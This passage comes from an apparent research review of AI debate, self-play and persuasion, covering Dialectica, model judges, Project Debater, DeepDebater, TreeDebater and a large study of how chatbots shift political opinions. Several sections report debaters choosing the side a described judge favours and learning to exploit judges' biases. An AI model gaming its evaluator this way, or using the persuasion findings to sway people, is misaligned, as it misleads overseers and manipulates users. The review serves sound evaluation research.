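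The researchers tested five pairs of models, without training any of them, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. When they looked for tasks with reliable answers, they found that most benchmarks were too easy or had too many errors in their answer keys. The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the proposer, whereas the other experiments rewarded the critic for disagreeing or instructed it to disagree. The researchers compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer.

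The table gives the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right:

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
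| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the pairs that benefited, the judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and its presence seemed to lead the judge to summarise what each side had said instead of working through the problem. Rebuttals made no difference in any of the pairs that benefited, and the judge in those pairs gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

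This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so a more general ability could be responsible. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Every judge came from the same company as its debaters, which may have made the critic easier to follow or given both models the same blind spots.

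Other evidence confirms that AI judges vary a good deal. In Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate, so adding judges may not be an easy defence against exploitation.

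Elasky and colleagues' condition fits the training experiments fairly well. The critics in the experiments by Wells and by Kenton and colleagues did the most damage when the judge was weak and reacted to tone instead of checking the claims. Developers could also test for the condition before training by measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

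That test does not apply to a question such as what the voting age should be. A judge can still check the facts a critic cites, such as turnout among young voters in countries that have lowered the age. But the question has no correct answer that the critic could be better than the judge at recognising, so nobody can establish in advance that the critic should change the judge's mind.

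## Self-improvement and argument quality on questions with no answer key

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can't measure progress by counting correct verdicts. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) describes Dialectica, a system designed to improve agents without picking winners either. Language models with different worldviews discuss a policy problem, reflect on the discussion and rewrite parts of their own prompts. A judge compares the resulting agents only after the discussions are over.

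### How Dialectica's agents rewrite their prompts

Bailey designed Dialectica for problems on which people disagree for legitimate reasons, such as food security and the design of justice systems. The experiments dealt with carbon markets, in which governments or companies pay for emission cuts made elsewhere. Most of the nine discussion questions were about the conflict between cutting emissions quickly and getting local communities' consent.

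Seven agents took part. They included an environmental scientist, an Indigenous rights advocate, an economist who put national prosperity first, and a "technology positivist" who trusted blockchain and AI more than public consultation. Within each experiment, all seven were the same language model with different prompts. The model's weights never changed, and the loop worked as follows:

1. A program builds the agent's prompt from its persona, notes from earlier rounds, recent claims by the other agents and, in some conditions, web search results. The prompt forbids the agent to assert facts from its training.
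2. The agent writes a statement, which all the other agents receive.
3. After everyone has spoken, each agent writes a private reflection on what worked, what failed and what to change.
4. The model condenses an agent's reflections on similar topics into a summary of lessons.
5. Once an agent has completed three discussions and summarised two topics, the model can revise its persona. It may change the worldview, priorities, style and preferred evidence, but not the areas of expertise.
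6. The program uses the revised persona to build the next prompt.

Each discussion had five rounds, so an agent went through 45 in all.

Dialectica is self-improvement by dialogue rather than competitive self-play, because Bailey did not tell the agents to win, persuade anyone or reach agreement. No agent loses and drops out, and a revision is kept simply because the model proposed it. Bailey reasons that agents with nothing to win have no incentive to bluff or tailor their arguments to a judge.

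The setup still has some competitive framing. The prompts call the discussions "debates" and list "strategic lessons" from earlier ones, and the reflections refer to the other agents as opponents. The environmental scientist's reflections note which points "resonated" and plan how to answer objections before anyone raises them. An agent could pick up a competitive debater's habits from this wording even though nobody rewards it for winning.

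### One agent's response to criticism

The environmental scientist's initial prompt put "ecological integrity above all" and rejected political compromise. The seventh discussion was about how carbon programmes could measure social fairness without excessive bureaucracy. In the opening round, the scientist proposed global standards with some local flexibility. The Indigenous rights advocate insisted on sovereignty, and in its reflection the scientist raised the concern that it had "underplayed the tension between global standards and local sovereignty". Its earlier statement had listed Indigenous knowledge as one of several things to measure. In its next statement, the scientist made that knowledge a foundation of the scheme and included communities in designing the solutions.

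This is a real but modest response to criticism. The same reflection also included plans to prepare case studies and use less jargon. The next four reflections included similar plans for concrete examples, but none of the later statements describes a particular Indigenous-led project, and the fifth still uses jargon such as "nested, flexible mechanisms".

The scientist's prompt changed more than its statements did. By the end of the ninth discussion, "ecological integrity above all" had disappeared from its priorities, which now began with "adaptive metrics validation". The Indigenous rights advocate kept its three original priorities and gained 14 more, including "hybrid governance models" and "measurable equity metrics". The technology positivist first argued that blockchain and AI made much consultation unnecessary, but ended by asking for pilot programmes and measures of fairness that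 communities had helped to define.

Bailey interprets this convergence as growing sophistication, but one would also expect seven copies of one model to converge after reading each other's vocabulary for 45 rounds. Environmental policy already has a long literature on community monitoring and shared design, and Bailey did not check the final statements against it. In this example, the scientist adopted a consideration that another agent had raised, which is useful but can happen without any agent discovering a new argument.

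### Better arguments or a style the judge prefers

After the discussions, the agents answered set questions on climate policy, environmental justice, economics and political strategy in 200 to 400 words, without web access. Each contest matched two versions of the same persona, so an economist only ever faced an economist. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winner. Bailey ran one tournament with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and another with OpenAI's o4-mini, which produced these Elo ratings:

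| Condition | Qwen3-30B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1143 | 1094 |
| Memory | 1136 | 1170 |
| Memory and web search | 1110 | 1204 |
| Memory and prompt rewriting | 1294 | 1234 |
| Memory, prompt rewriting and web search | 1316 | 1278 |

The fairest comparison is between memory alone and memory with rewriting, because both groups answered from the same template. Rewriting added 158 points for Qwen and 64 for o4-mini, which correspond to expected win rates of 71% and 59%.

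The baseline is a worse comparison because its agents received a shorter prompt that gave only a role and asked for general knowledge. The other agents had a full persona and an instruction to show the thinking they had developed through experience. GPT-4.1 was instructed to favour the expert with "nuanced understanding through extensive engagement with these issues", so the baseline agents would have been at a disadvantage even if the others had learned nothing from the discussions.

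Bailey also reports that rewriting raised Qwen to essentially the level of the untrained o4-mini. In a third tournament that included both models, the best-equipped Qwen agents scored 1114 and the baseline o4-mini agents 1173, which implies that Qwen would win about 42% of the contests between them. Bailey appears to have run the discussions only once per condition. The scores are fairly precise for those particular agents because there were many contests, but a second set of discussions might have produced better or worse agents.

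Retrieved information explains little of the gain. Adding web search to memory lowered Qwen's rating by 26 points and raised o4-mini's by 34, but a different statistical model of the same contests reversed the order of o4-mini's two conditions. Rewriting helped both models even without web access.

It is harder to tell whether the arguments improved or only came to match a style that GPT-4.1 scored highly. Its scoring guide gave 35% of the weight to depth of knowledge, 25% each to evidence and strategic thinking, and 15% to fairness and the people affected. It also included instructions to look for trade-offs, obstacles to implementation and marginalised voices. The rewritten prompts are full of terms for these things, so an agent could gain credit by mentioning them without working out how they fit together.

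The result isn't just a quirk of GPT-4.1. Human judges who compared a random fifth of the contests blind agreed with GPT-4.1 80% of the time, and Qwen, which Bailey used to rejudge every contest, agreed with it 84% of the time. But fluent policy language may sway both people and models. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition for debate systems that retrieve evidence, reports strong agreement among leading models acting as judges, but their consensus differed most from the official verdicts when judging whether a reply was accurate and well supported.

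*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) proposes tests that could distinguish between the two explanations. It changes the presentation of scientific ideas while keeping their content fixed, then compares a plainly written strong idea with an impressively written weak one. Bailey could apply the same tests to Dialectica by having someone rewrite the winning answers in plain language before judging them again.

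The experiment also lacks a strong human-written baseline. The original personas describe what each agent values but include no advice on how to argue about carbon markets. A fairer opponent would be an agent with a prompt written by a specialist and as long as the rewritten prompts.

### Arguing for and against a model's beliefs

Dialectica's judge rated how expert an answer seemed, and nobody measured whether the answer persuaded anyone. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion and quality separately in debates on moral and opinion questions. The experiment didn't train the debaters, so it is relevant mainly as evidence about the reward that self-play would use.

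The researchers started with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a pupil who badly needs to pass. Others were disputed opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times, required a clear stance and recorded the most common answer. They then reworded each question and discarded it if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

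This procedure measures consistency, which may be all that "belief" can mean here, but it also removes the questions that models answer inconsistently. Many of the remaining questions are hardly contested, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or whether to mock a short person in a supermarket.

Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's beliefs. A model that had put duty above revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. All four models switched sides far more often with a description than without one. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play this character and had instructions to stay objective.

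Carro and colleagues used two debate formats, with three speeches of about 200 words per side. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying and had the last word. The second speaker had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings of models. Simultaneous debates avoided this problem because neither side saw the other's speech until both had finished the round. The researchers also swapped the order in which the judge read the speeches.

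OpenAI's o3 was the most persuasive model in simultaneous debates, with an Elo rating of 110.7 on a scale centred on zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. Carro and colleagues also rated each model separately by side, and every model scored higher when it defended the side that matched its beliefs. The same was true in consultancy.

They then had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often preferred the argument against the model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence, with p-values below 0.0001. It judged that argument less aggressive only 46.4% of the time, so models were slightly more aggressive when arguing for a side they rejected.

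Even a small difference in quality could have produced those p-values. Four models, 145 questions and three pairs for each would give 1,740 comparisons per criterion, and with that many, a preference of about 55% would be enough to reach a p-value that low.

### Why the better-rated side lost

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people. They question how far this applies to language models. They also think the persuasion result supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

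A simpler explanation is that the models' beliefs were usually the easier side to defend. A speech against taking bribes needs little evidence because the judge already agrees, while a speech in favour has to be clear and well supported to have any chance, and will probably still lose.

The judge's decisions fit this explanation. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different models arguing each side, it favoured the same answer 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates and 85.9% in sequential ones. In consultancy the figure was 77.7%. Because this measure counts whichever answer wins more often, a judge choosing at random would score about 58%, 61% and 64% respectively. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions.

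The misleading descriptions of the judge may also have contributed. A debater defending the side it rejected could write arguments for the vindictive judge described to it, then lose before a neutral one.

To test whether believing an answer helps a model argue for it, researchers could find two models that disagree on a question and have both argue for the same answer. If the model that believed the answer did better, it could not be because it had the easier side.

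This pattern creates a problem for self-play that rewards only winning. Suppose a judge accepts one answer to a question in 85% of debates, whoever argues for it. A careless speech for that answer will usually beat a careful speech for the other. If training reinforces every winning speech, it will mostly reinforce speeches for the answer the judge favors. In Carro's experiment, GPT-5-chat rated those speeches as less clear and less well supported.

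Arnesen and colleagues' training method avoids part of this problem. It compares two speeches for the same answer to the same question, so the answer's popularity doesn't determine which speech the model learns from. The comparison should also keep the speaking order fixed, because the second speakers in Carro's study had an advantage that didn't come from better arguments.

Assigning the sides would also be safer. A debater that can choose its side and has information about the judge can win more often by picking the answer the judge already favors. The models in this experiment tended to do that without any training.

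Even with these precautions, a reward for winning improves arguments only where the judge responds to their quality. If the verdict is nearly fixed before the debate, a debater could argue the unpopular side much better without any change in its reward. A separate reward for clarity or evidence might help, but a model would have to assign it, and debaters could learn to exploit that model as they did the judges in mathematics.

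### The same gap with human readers

People's impressions of an argument can also differ from how well it holds up. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 debates about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models. Each model debated on its own, as a team of agents that drafted and selected replies, and as a team that could also retrieve arguments from a database.

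Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters in two ways. For the first ranking, 3,234 people in the UK read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. For the second, the researchers used a formal theory of dialogue to record the claims each speaker was committed to. A speaker lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own.

All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students for persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student who had come 15th with readers was first, and students took five of the top ten places. The extra machinery moved every model up the readers' ranking and down the formal one:

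| Model | Readers' rank, alone | Readers' rank, team with retrieval | Formal rank, alone | Formal rank, team with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically, but the formal ranking is rather weak evidence for this. The outcome depended on whether a model considered one of its own moves a concession, and no independent judge decided when it had lost, so a stubborn debater could rank above a reasonable one. Each debater also took part in relatively few debates, and Mistral Medium on its own never faced a student.

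The readers' ranking is more reliable, because different age groups and political groups produced similar rankings. But individual readers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so self-play that used one person's verdict on each debate would have a very noisy reward.

### How closely model judges match people

Cost is the main reason for using model judges, since even the small self-play experiment on reading comprehension needed about 20,000 verdicts. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on 13,952 comparisons between arguments on 20 debate topics. The models judged logic, rhetorical effectiveness and helpfulness in resolving a disagreement. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reached an agreement of 0.493 with human choices, where 0 is chance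 and 1 is perfect. Rankings derived from the choices had correlations of between 0.33 and 0.48 with the human rankings.

Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how much better a second person would have done. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste.

The models were much more consistent with themselves than with people, changing their answers in less than 7.75% of cases over three runs. Consistency is normally good in a judge, but it also means that a debater that discovers a bias, such as one toward authoritative language, can exploit it repeatedly.

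*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a test of 50 argument pairs on a single topic. A model judge agreed with the majority of human readers on 72% of the pairs, and in most comparisons it matched the other readers at least as well as an individual person did. This suggests that a model can be a reasonable stand-in for one reader when the arguments have not been optimised to persuade it. Self-play is a harder test because training favours arguments that the judge gets wrong.

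### When the listener matters more than the speaker

Whether a model changes its answer may depend more on the model than on the argument. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models independently label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explain their choices. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one model the other's label and explanation and had it answer again. An influence score of 0 meant that the model answering again never moved towards the other's answer, and 1 meant that it always did.

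The main comparison used four models on three tasks. Across models, the average influence on others had a standard deviation of 0.10, while the average influence accepted from others had a standard deviation of 0.19. By this measure, the listener mattered almost twice as much as the speaker. The ratio depends on which models take part, and including some much weaker speakers would presumably narrow the difference.

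A confident model could still be influenced. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same sarcasm label in all ten attempts for about 98% of the texts, yet its influence score as a listener was 0.89.

Models sometimes changed position even when given no argument. Qwen 72B scored only 0.13 when it disagreed with Llama 70B about sarcasm, but 0.53 when the researchers removed both models' explanations and left only the labels. Qwen's explanation had apparently helped it hold its position, and a differing label alone was enough to shift it.

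The content of an explanation still mattered. In another test, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers of Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, so that each model saw its own answer attributed to the other. Both models then tended to favor the answer and explanation that GPT-OSS had written, regardless of which model they were attributed to.

These findings matter more for some persuasion scores than for others. They strengthen the suspicion that the high success rates in Ju and colleagues' experiment were partly due to gullible listeners.

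An Elo rating from debates is less vulnerable to this problem, because a judge who is easily swayed by everyone helps both debaters and may not change their ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when different judges are swayed by different speakers, and Laustsen and colleagues found signs of that too. Llama gave way more readily to other models than to copies of itself, while GPT-OSS did the reverse. A self-play experiment in which the judge is another copy of the debater could therefore mislead researchers about how well the debater would do with a different model as judge, let alone a person.

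Applying this to contested questions takes some extrapolation, because the labelling tasks have accepted answers and the listener was reconsidering its own answer instead of choosing between two rival answers. The listener may matter even more on moral questions, since Carro's judge rarely abandoned its preferred side.

Researchers can measure how easily advocates sway a model judge before they start training. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) collected 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. They kept the facts of each case fixed, varied the strength of the advocate on each side, and recorded how often a model judge changed its decision. A debater can't learn from a judge that never changes its decision, and a judge that always sides with the stronger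 advocate is deciding on the advocates' skill instead of the case.

Varying the judge's initial beliefs would also help. In their later debates on science and technology, Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a prior belief and let them revise it if they found strong enough reasons in the debate. If a self-play debater could persuade judges who started on opposite sides of a question such as the voting age, it would be harder to attribute its success to telling them what they already believed.

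## Debating systems built on human debate practice

Dialectica's agents began with values to defend but no advice on how to debate. Other developers have built systems around the habits of competitive debaters, who reuse stock arguments, file evidence under headings and rehearse their replies. These systems did not learn by self-play, but they indicate how well a machine can argue with human debating knowledge built in. That makes them a much tougher baseline for self-play than a prompt such as "You're god".

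### Newspapers and stock arguments

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012, well before today's language models. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the program, which debates people live. Each side has 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion (the proposal under debate), then gives two four-minute speeches and a two-minute closing statement.

The program took most of its material from a collection of about 400 million newspaper articles and a library of passages that people had written or edited. It searched the articles for sentences that looked like relevant claims or evidence, ranked them with neural networks, and used a classifier to sort them into those for and against the motion. The library covered themes that recur across debates. If the motion was to ban something, for example, the program could draw on a passage arguing that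 a ban would create a black market.

To prepare rebuttals, the program listed claims that the opponent might make, used speech recognition to detect them, and gave the prepared reply to any it recognised. It then used templates to arrange all the material into speeches. Across 78 motions, newspaper material made up 42% of the words, the library 27%, canned text 18% and rebuttals the rest. Nearly all the content therefore came from people, and the program chose and arranged it. Speeches on the lowest-rated motions were about half as long as those on the highest-rated ones, mainly because the program had found less newspaper material.

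Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Argument Invention from First Principles*, compiled a library of 37 recurring themes, each with a pair of opposing claims, to imitate what human debaters do when they know little about a topic. At least one theme applied to 87% of 689 motions, although two very broad themes each covered nearly a third. Annotators also found at least one of the library's claims in 87% of 184 recorded speeches by experienced debaters, or 62% without the three broadest themes. The speakers usually implied the claim instead of stating it. People evidently rely on stock arguments too, so a machine can sound like a competent debater without offering a new argument.

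### How audiences rated Project Debater

In the system's best-known match, held in February 2019 before about 800 people, it argued for subsidising preschools and Harish Natarajan, a former European universities champion, argued against. Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with the motion and 13% disagreed. Afterwards, according to Felix's *‘Should we subsidise pre-schools?’* (2019), 62% agreed and 30% disagreed, so Natarajan won.

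Slonim and colleagues point out that the machine had only 21% of the audience left to convince, while Natarajan had 87%. That could explain a small gain for the machine, but its side lost 17 points. However, when most listeners start on one side, almost any competent speech for the other side may move some of them, so a single vote isn't enough to separate Natarajan's skill from this effect.

Most of the same audience (58%) said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge more than its human opponent had. Slonim says in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that this happened in almost all the system's debates with people. Its record in persuasion was more mixed. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that it won one debate and nearly tied another in 2018.

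In a broader test, Slonim and colleagues compared several opening speeches on each of 78 motions. Fifteen crowd workers rated each speech without knowing who or what had produced it. Project Debater scored a little below human experts and above every other system. It also scored higher than speeches that only strung together its newspaper arguments, even though people had removed the faulty ones. Since those arguments were, if anything, better than the ones in Project Debater's full speeches, its framing, stock passages and ordering of points must have helped.

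Much of this machinery may now be unnecessary for an opening speech. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) simply asked GPT-4.1 for 600-word speeches on the same topics, and five model judges all rated them above the human experts' speeches. However, no people rated the new speeches, and the experts' speeches were transcripts of live recordings, which tend to read less smoothly than written prose. The strongest judges ranked the older speeches much as people had, but one of them scored speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, almost two points out of five lower than people did. If model judges exaggerate differences in fluency, they may also exaggerate GPT-4.1's lead.

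Slonim and colleagues doubted that a machine could win a debate with a strategy that people can't follow, since the audience decides who wins. This may rule out a debating equivalent of an inexplicable winning move in Go, but not an argument that people can follow easily but had never put together. Wojtowicz's work on persuasion leaves that possibility open.

### An archive of debaters' evidence

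The IBM researchers also noted that there was not enough structured debate data to train a debating system. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz et al., 2024) has since compiled 3.5 million documents that American school and college debaters shared online, covering topics from 2014 to 2022. About two-thirds of the collection comes from policy debate, in which two teams argue over a specific government plan for about 90 minutes. Judges care more about the evidence than the delivery, and debaters often read the evidence aloud very quickly.

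Each document is a "card" containing a passage from a published source, with the important parts underlined and the words to be read aloud highlighted. A "tag" above the passage gives a short, openly partisan summary of what the passage is supposed to prove. Debaters often write the tag first and then look for a source that fits it.

Debaters also copy one another often. When Roush and colleagues removed cards with nearly identical spoken text, the number of cards fell from 2.6 million to about 693,000. The archive therefore records both which arguments debaters have made and which ones they found worth repeating. Hugging Face, which hosted the archive, removed it in May 2026 because it exposed debaters' personal details, and an anonymised version returned in July.

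### DeepDebater's teams of agents

DeepDebater, a system from 2025, uses this archive to play full policy debates. It divides the work as a debate team might, with separate groups of language-model agents for tasks such as building the opening case, conducting cross-examination and writing rebuttals. Within a group, agents search the archive by keyword, draft an argument around the cards they find, criticise the draft and revise it. The system quotes the cards word for word but rewrites their tags to suit the case. A round costs between one and three dollars with a small version of GPT-4.1.

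The developers call the system "superpersuasive". They report that it consistently won simulated rounds, judged by a language model, against human-written cases, and that a small panel of expert debate coaches preferred its arguments, evidence and cases. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and do not claim statistical significance. They also warn that a model judge may favour a related model's style or a familiar format, and that coaches' preferences may not match what persuades the public.

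The evaluation did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so its results do not show that the system is "superpersuasive" in the ordinary sense. Coaches judge one type of argument quality, which is how well a case is built by the standards of policy debate, and those standards can be peculiar. The developers acknowledge that their agents may favour unlikely but catastrophic scenarios, as elite human debaters do. An argument that a policy would lead to human extinction can win a debate round but seem absurd to voters.

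A small experiment also suggests that the coaches' verdict may not apply to every model that prepares evidence. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared 30 cards by college debaters with versions that a GPT-4 model made from the same source texts. The students' cards scored higher for logical reasoning, and 97% of them contained cause-and-effect reasoning, compared with 37% of the model's. Scores for credibility and emotional appeal did not differ significantly.

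Length may explain part of the gap. The model's spoken passages averaged 24 words, which leaves little room for a cause, an effect and the link between them, while the students' averaged 67. The model also worked from a single prompt, whereas DeepDebater's agents criticise and revise. The two results are compatible, but they make it harder to know what DeepDebater's coaches were responding to. A comparison with the same model, given the same archive but no teams of agents, would have shown whether the division of labour improved the arguments.

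### Rehearsing replies on a tree

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, come closer to the search that made self-play work in Go. Before a debate, their system, TreeDebater, builds a "rehearsal tree" for each claim it might make. The branches are counterarguments, answers to those counterarguments, and so on. TreeDebater then estimates how well the claim will hold up:

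strength of an argument = its own score − *γ* × strength of the best reply to it

Here *γ* discounts the reply because the opponent may not use it. A reply's strength depends on the best answer to it, and so on down the tree.

Suppose *γ* is 0.5, a claim scores 0.8, and the opponent has two replies, which score 0.6 and 0.4. If the debater looks only one step ahead, the claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Now suppose the debater's answer to the first reply scores 0.8, but their answer to the second scores only 0.2. The replies' strengths fall to 0.2 and 0.3, and the claim's rises to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The second reply, which looked weaker at first, is now the greater threat, so the debater should prepare for that one.

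The scores are based on human judgments. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on ratings from Kialo, a website where people arrange arguments in trees, to predict how much one argument supports or damages another. The models predicted the human rating correctly 67% of the time for supporting arguments and 72% for attacks. These errors matter because the formula searches for the highest-scoring reply at every step, and that reply will often be one that the model has overrated.

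During the debate, a second tree records which claims each side has made, attacked or left unanswered, like a human debater's notes. TreeDebater uses it to decide whether to propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack or rebut. A simulated audience then suggests revisions to the speech, drawing on examples from human debates, and TreeDebater uses a speech synthesiser to check that the result fits the time limit.

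Wang and colleagues tested TreeDebater against Agent4Debate, an earlier AI debating system, with listeners recruited online. In one test, each system wrote its own version of the same debate speech, and listeners said which they preferred. When both systems ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, TreeDebater won 27 comparisons, lost 17 and tied 16. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. With DeepSeek-V3, TreeDebater won 33, lost 13 and tied 20, a result much harder to attribute to chance.

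The results for complete debates were less clear. With Gemini, TreeDebater won more opinion shifts than its opponent, by 46% to 13%, but on only four motions. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30% on seven motions, and Agent4Debate's rebuttals and closing speeches received higher ratings. On four of those seven motions, the same side won whichever system argued for it, so the listeners' own views probably decided many of the votes. The time limit also hurt Agent4Debate, because its speeches always ran over, especially the closings, and the experimenters cut off the excess.

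The best evidence that the trees helped comes from which points the systems chose to address. Agent4Debate spent its rebuttals answering the opponent's latest speech. TreeDebater, like human experts, also returned to its own earlier claims and attacked points elsewhere in the debate. When Wang and colleagues removed the tree that tracks the debate, TreeDebater's choices became less varied. The trees therefore made the system better at managing a debate the way skilled people do, which isn't a new tactic.

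The claims seem to have been predictable, because a new claim in a debate often matched something in the rehearsal tree that TreeDebater had built for the other side. This suggests that the search mostly prepared good replies to obvious arguments, though it doesn't prove that people had already made those arguments, since the same underlying model wrote both the tree and the speech. Like a self-play opponent, the tree shares the blind spots of the model that builds it.

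### New links between old evidence

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also adopts the reuse of past arguments as a principle, describing debate as recalling and adapting them. The system retrieves passages from past debates, labelled with seven standard forms of reasoning, and fits them to the current dispute. Human experts preferred its debates to those of other AI systems in more than 75% of comparisons, a preference for skilful reuse rather than for the discovery of new arguments.

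The same problem affects DeepDebater's wins over human-authored cases. DeepDebater quotes only cards that debaters have already prepared, but a program can search far more cards than a team of students can read, and it can revise a case many times before the round. DeepDebater may therefore beat the students' case with arguments that other students made years earlier.

Linking an old card to a new conclusion could still produce a new argument. In one published sample round, DeepDebater argued that the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the European Union. It retrieved a card from a commentary on global organised crime by the security researcher Marina Caparini. The claim in the original 18-word tag was that organised crime kills more people than armed conflict and harms the environment and health care. DeepDebater replaced it with a tag of about 180 words that presented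 the card as proof that a North American union was necessary.

Caparini's commentary calls for international cooperation, with examples including fake medicines in Africa and Asia and distorted property markets in Germany and the United Kingdom. If DeepDebater's argument contains anything new, it is the step from organised crime to a continental union, which is also the step the card supports least. A coach might admire this link as a clever use of old evidence, but a sceptical voter would ask why an ordinary policing treaty wouldn't be enough.

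Researchers could use OpenDebateEvidence to test whether such links are new, much as records of human games helped test the novelty of AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences. They could search it for earlier cases that joined the same evidence to the same conclusion, then ask coaches whether they had heard the argument elsewhere. Roush and colleagues have used a language model to label 85,600 cards for how unusual their arguments are and how well they would survive a rebuttal, but they have not checked the labels against expert judgments at scale. A machine's links would count as discoveries if they were absent from the archive, unfamiliar to the coaches and convincing to people who had read the evidence.

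## Theories of persuasion against optimization on real listeners

Few of the experiments with debating systems measured whether listeners changed their minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured this on a very large scale by having language models talk to people about British politics. The models had no opponent, so this wasn't self-play. But the study tested both human-written strategies and replies optimised on how far earlier listeners' views had shifted, which is probably the nearest substitute for a head-to-head test before a human audience.

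The three experiments had 42,357 participants, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, the participant rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100. One position was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant then exchanged between two and ten messages with one of 19 models and rated the position again. Most people in the control groups chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as dogs.

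The average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Talking to GPT-4.5 shifted people's views about 50% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

### Seven strategies and a plain instruction

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to most of the conversations. One prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and this plain instruction moved opinion by 8.34 points. The other seven drew on research into political persuasion. The table gives each prompt's effect relative to the plain instruction, averaged over all the experiments, and its information density in the third experiment:

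| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain instruction | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
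| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's core moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The margin of error is a little under half a point, so norms and storytelling made no detectable difference, while moral reframing and deep canvassing reduced persuasion. People had written both the best and the worst instructions. Picking one of the seven strategies at random would have added only about 0.4 points over using no strategy, so most of the benefit depended on knowing which one to pick.

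The models were not especially good at picking strategies. When the prompt described every strategy and let them choose, they did 0.9 points worse than when it told them to use information. Ju and colleagues' small models had the same difficulty when persuading other models.

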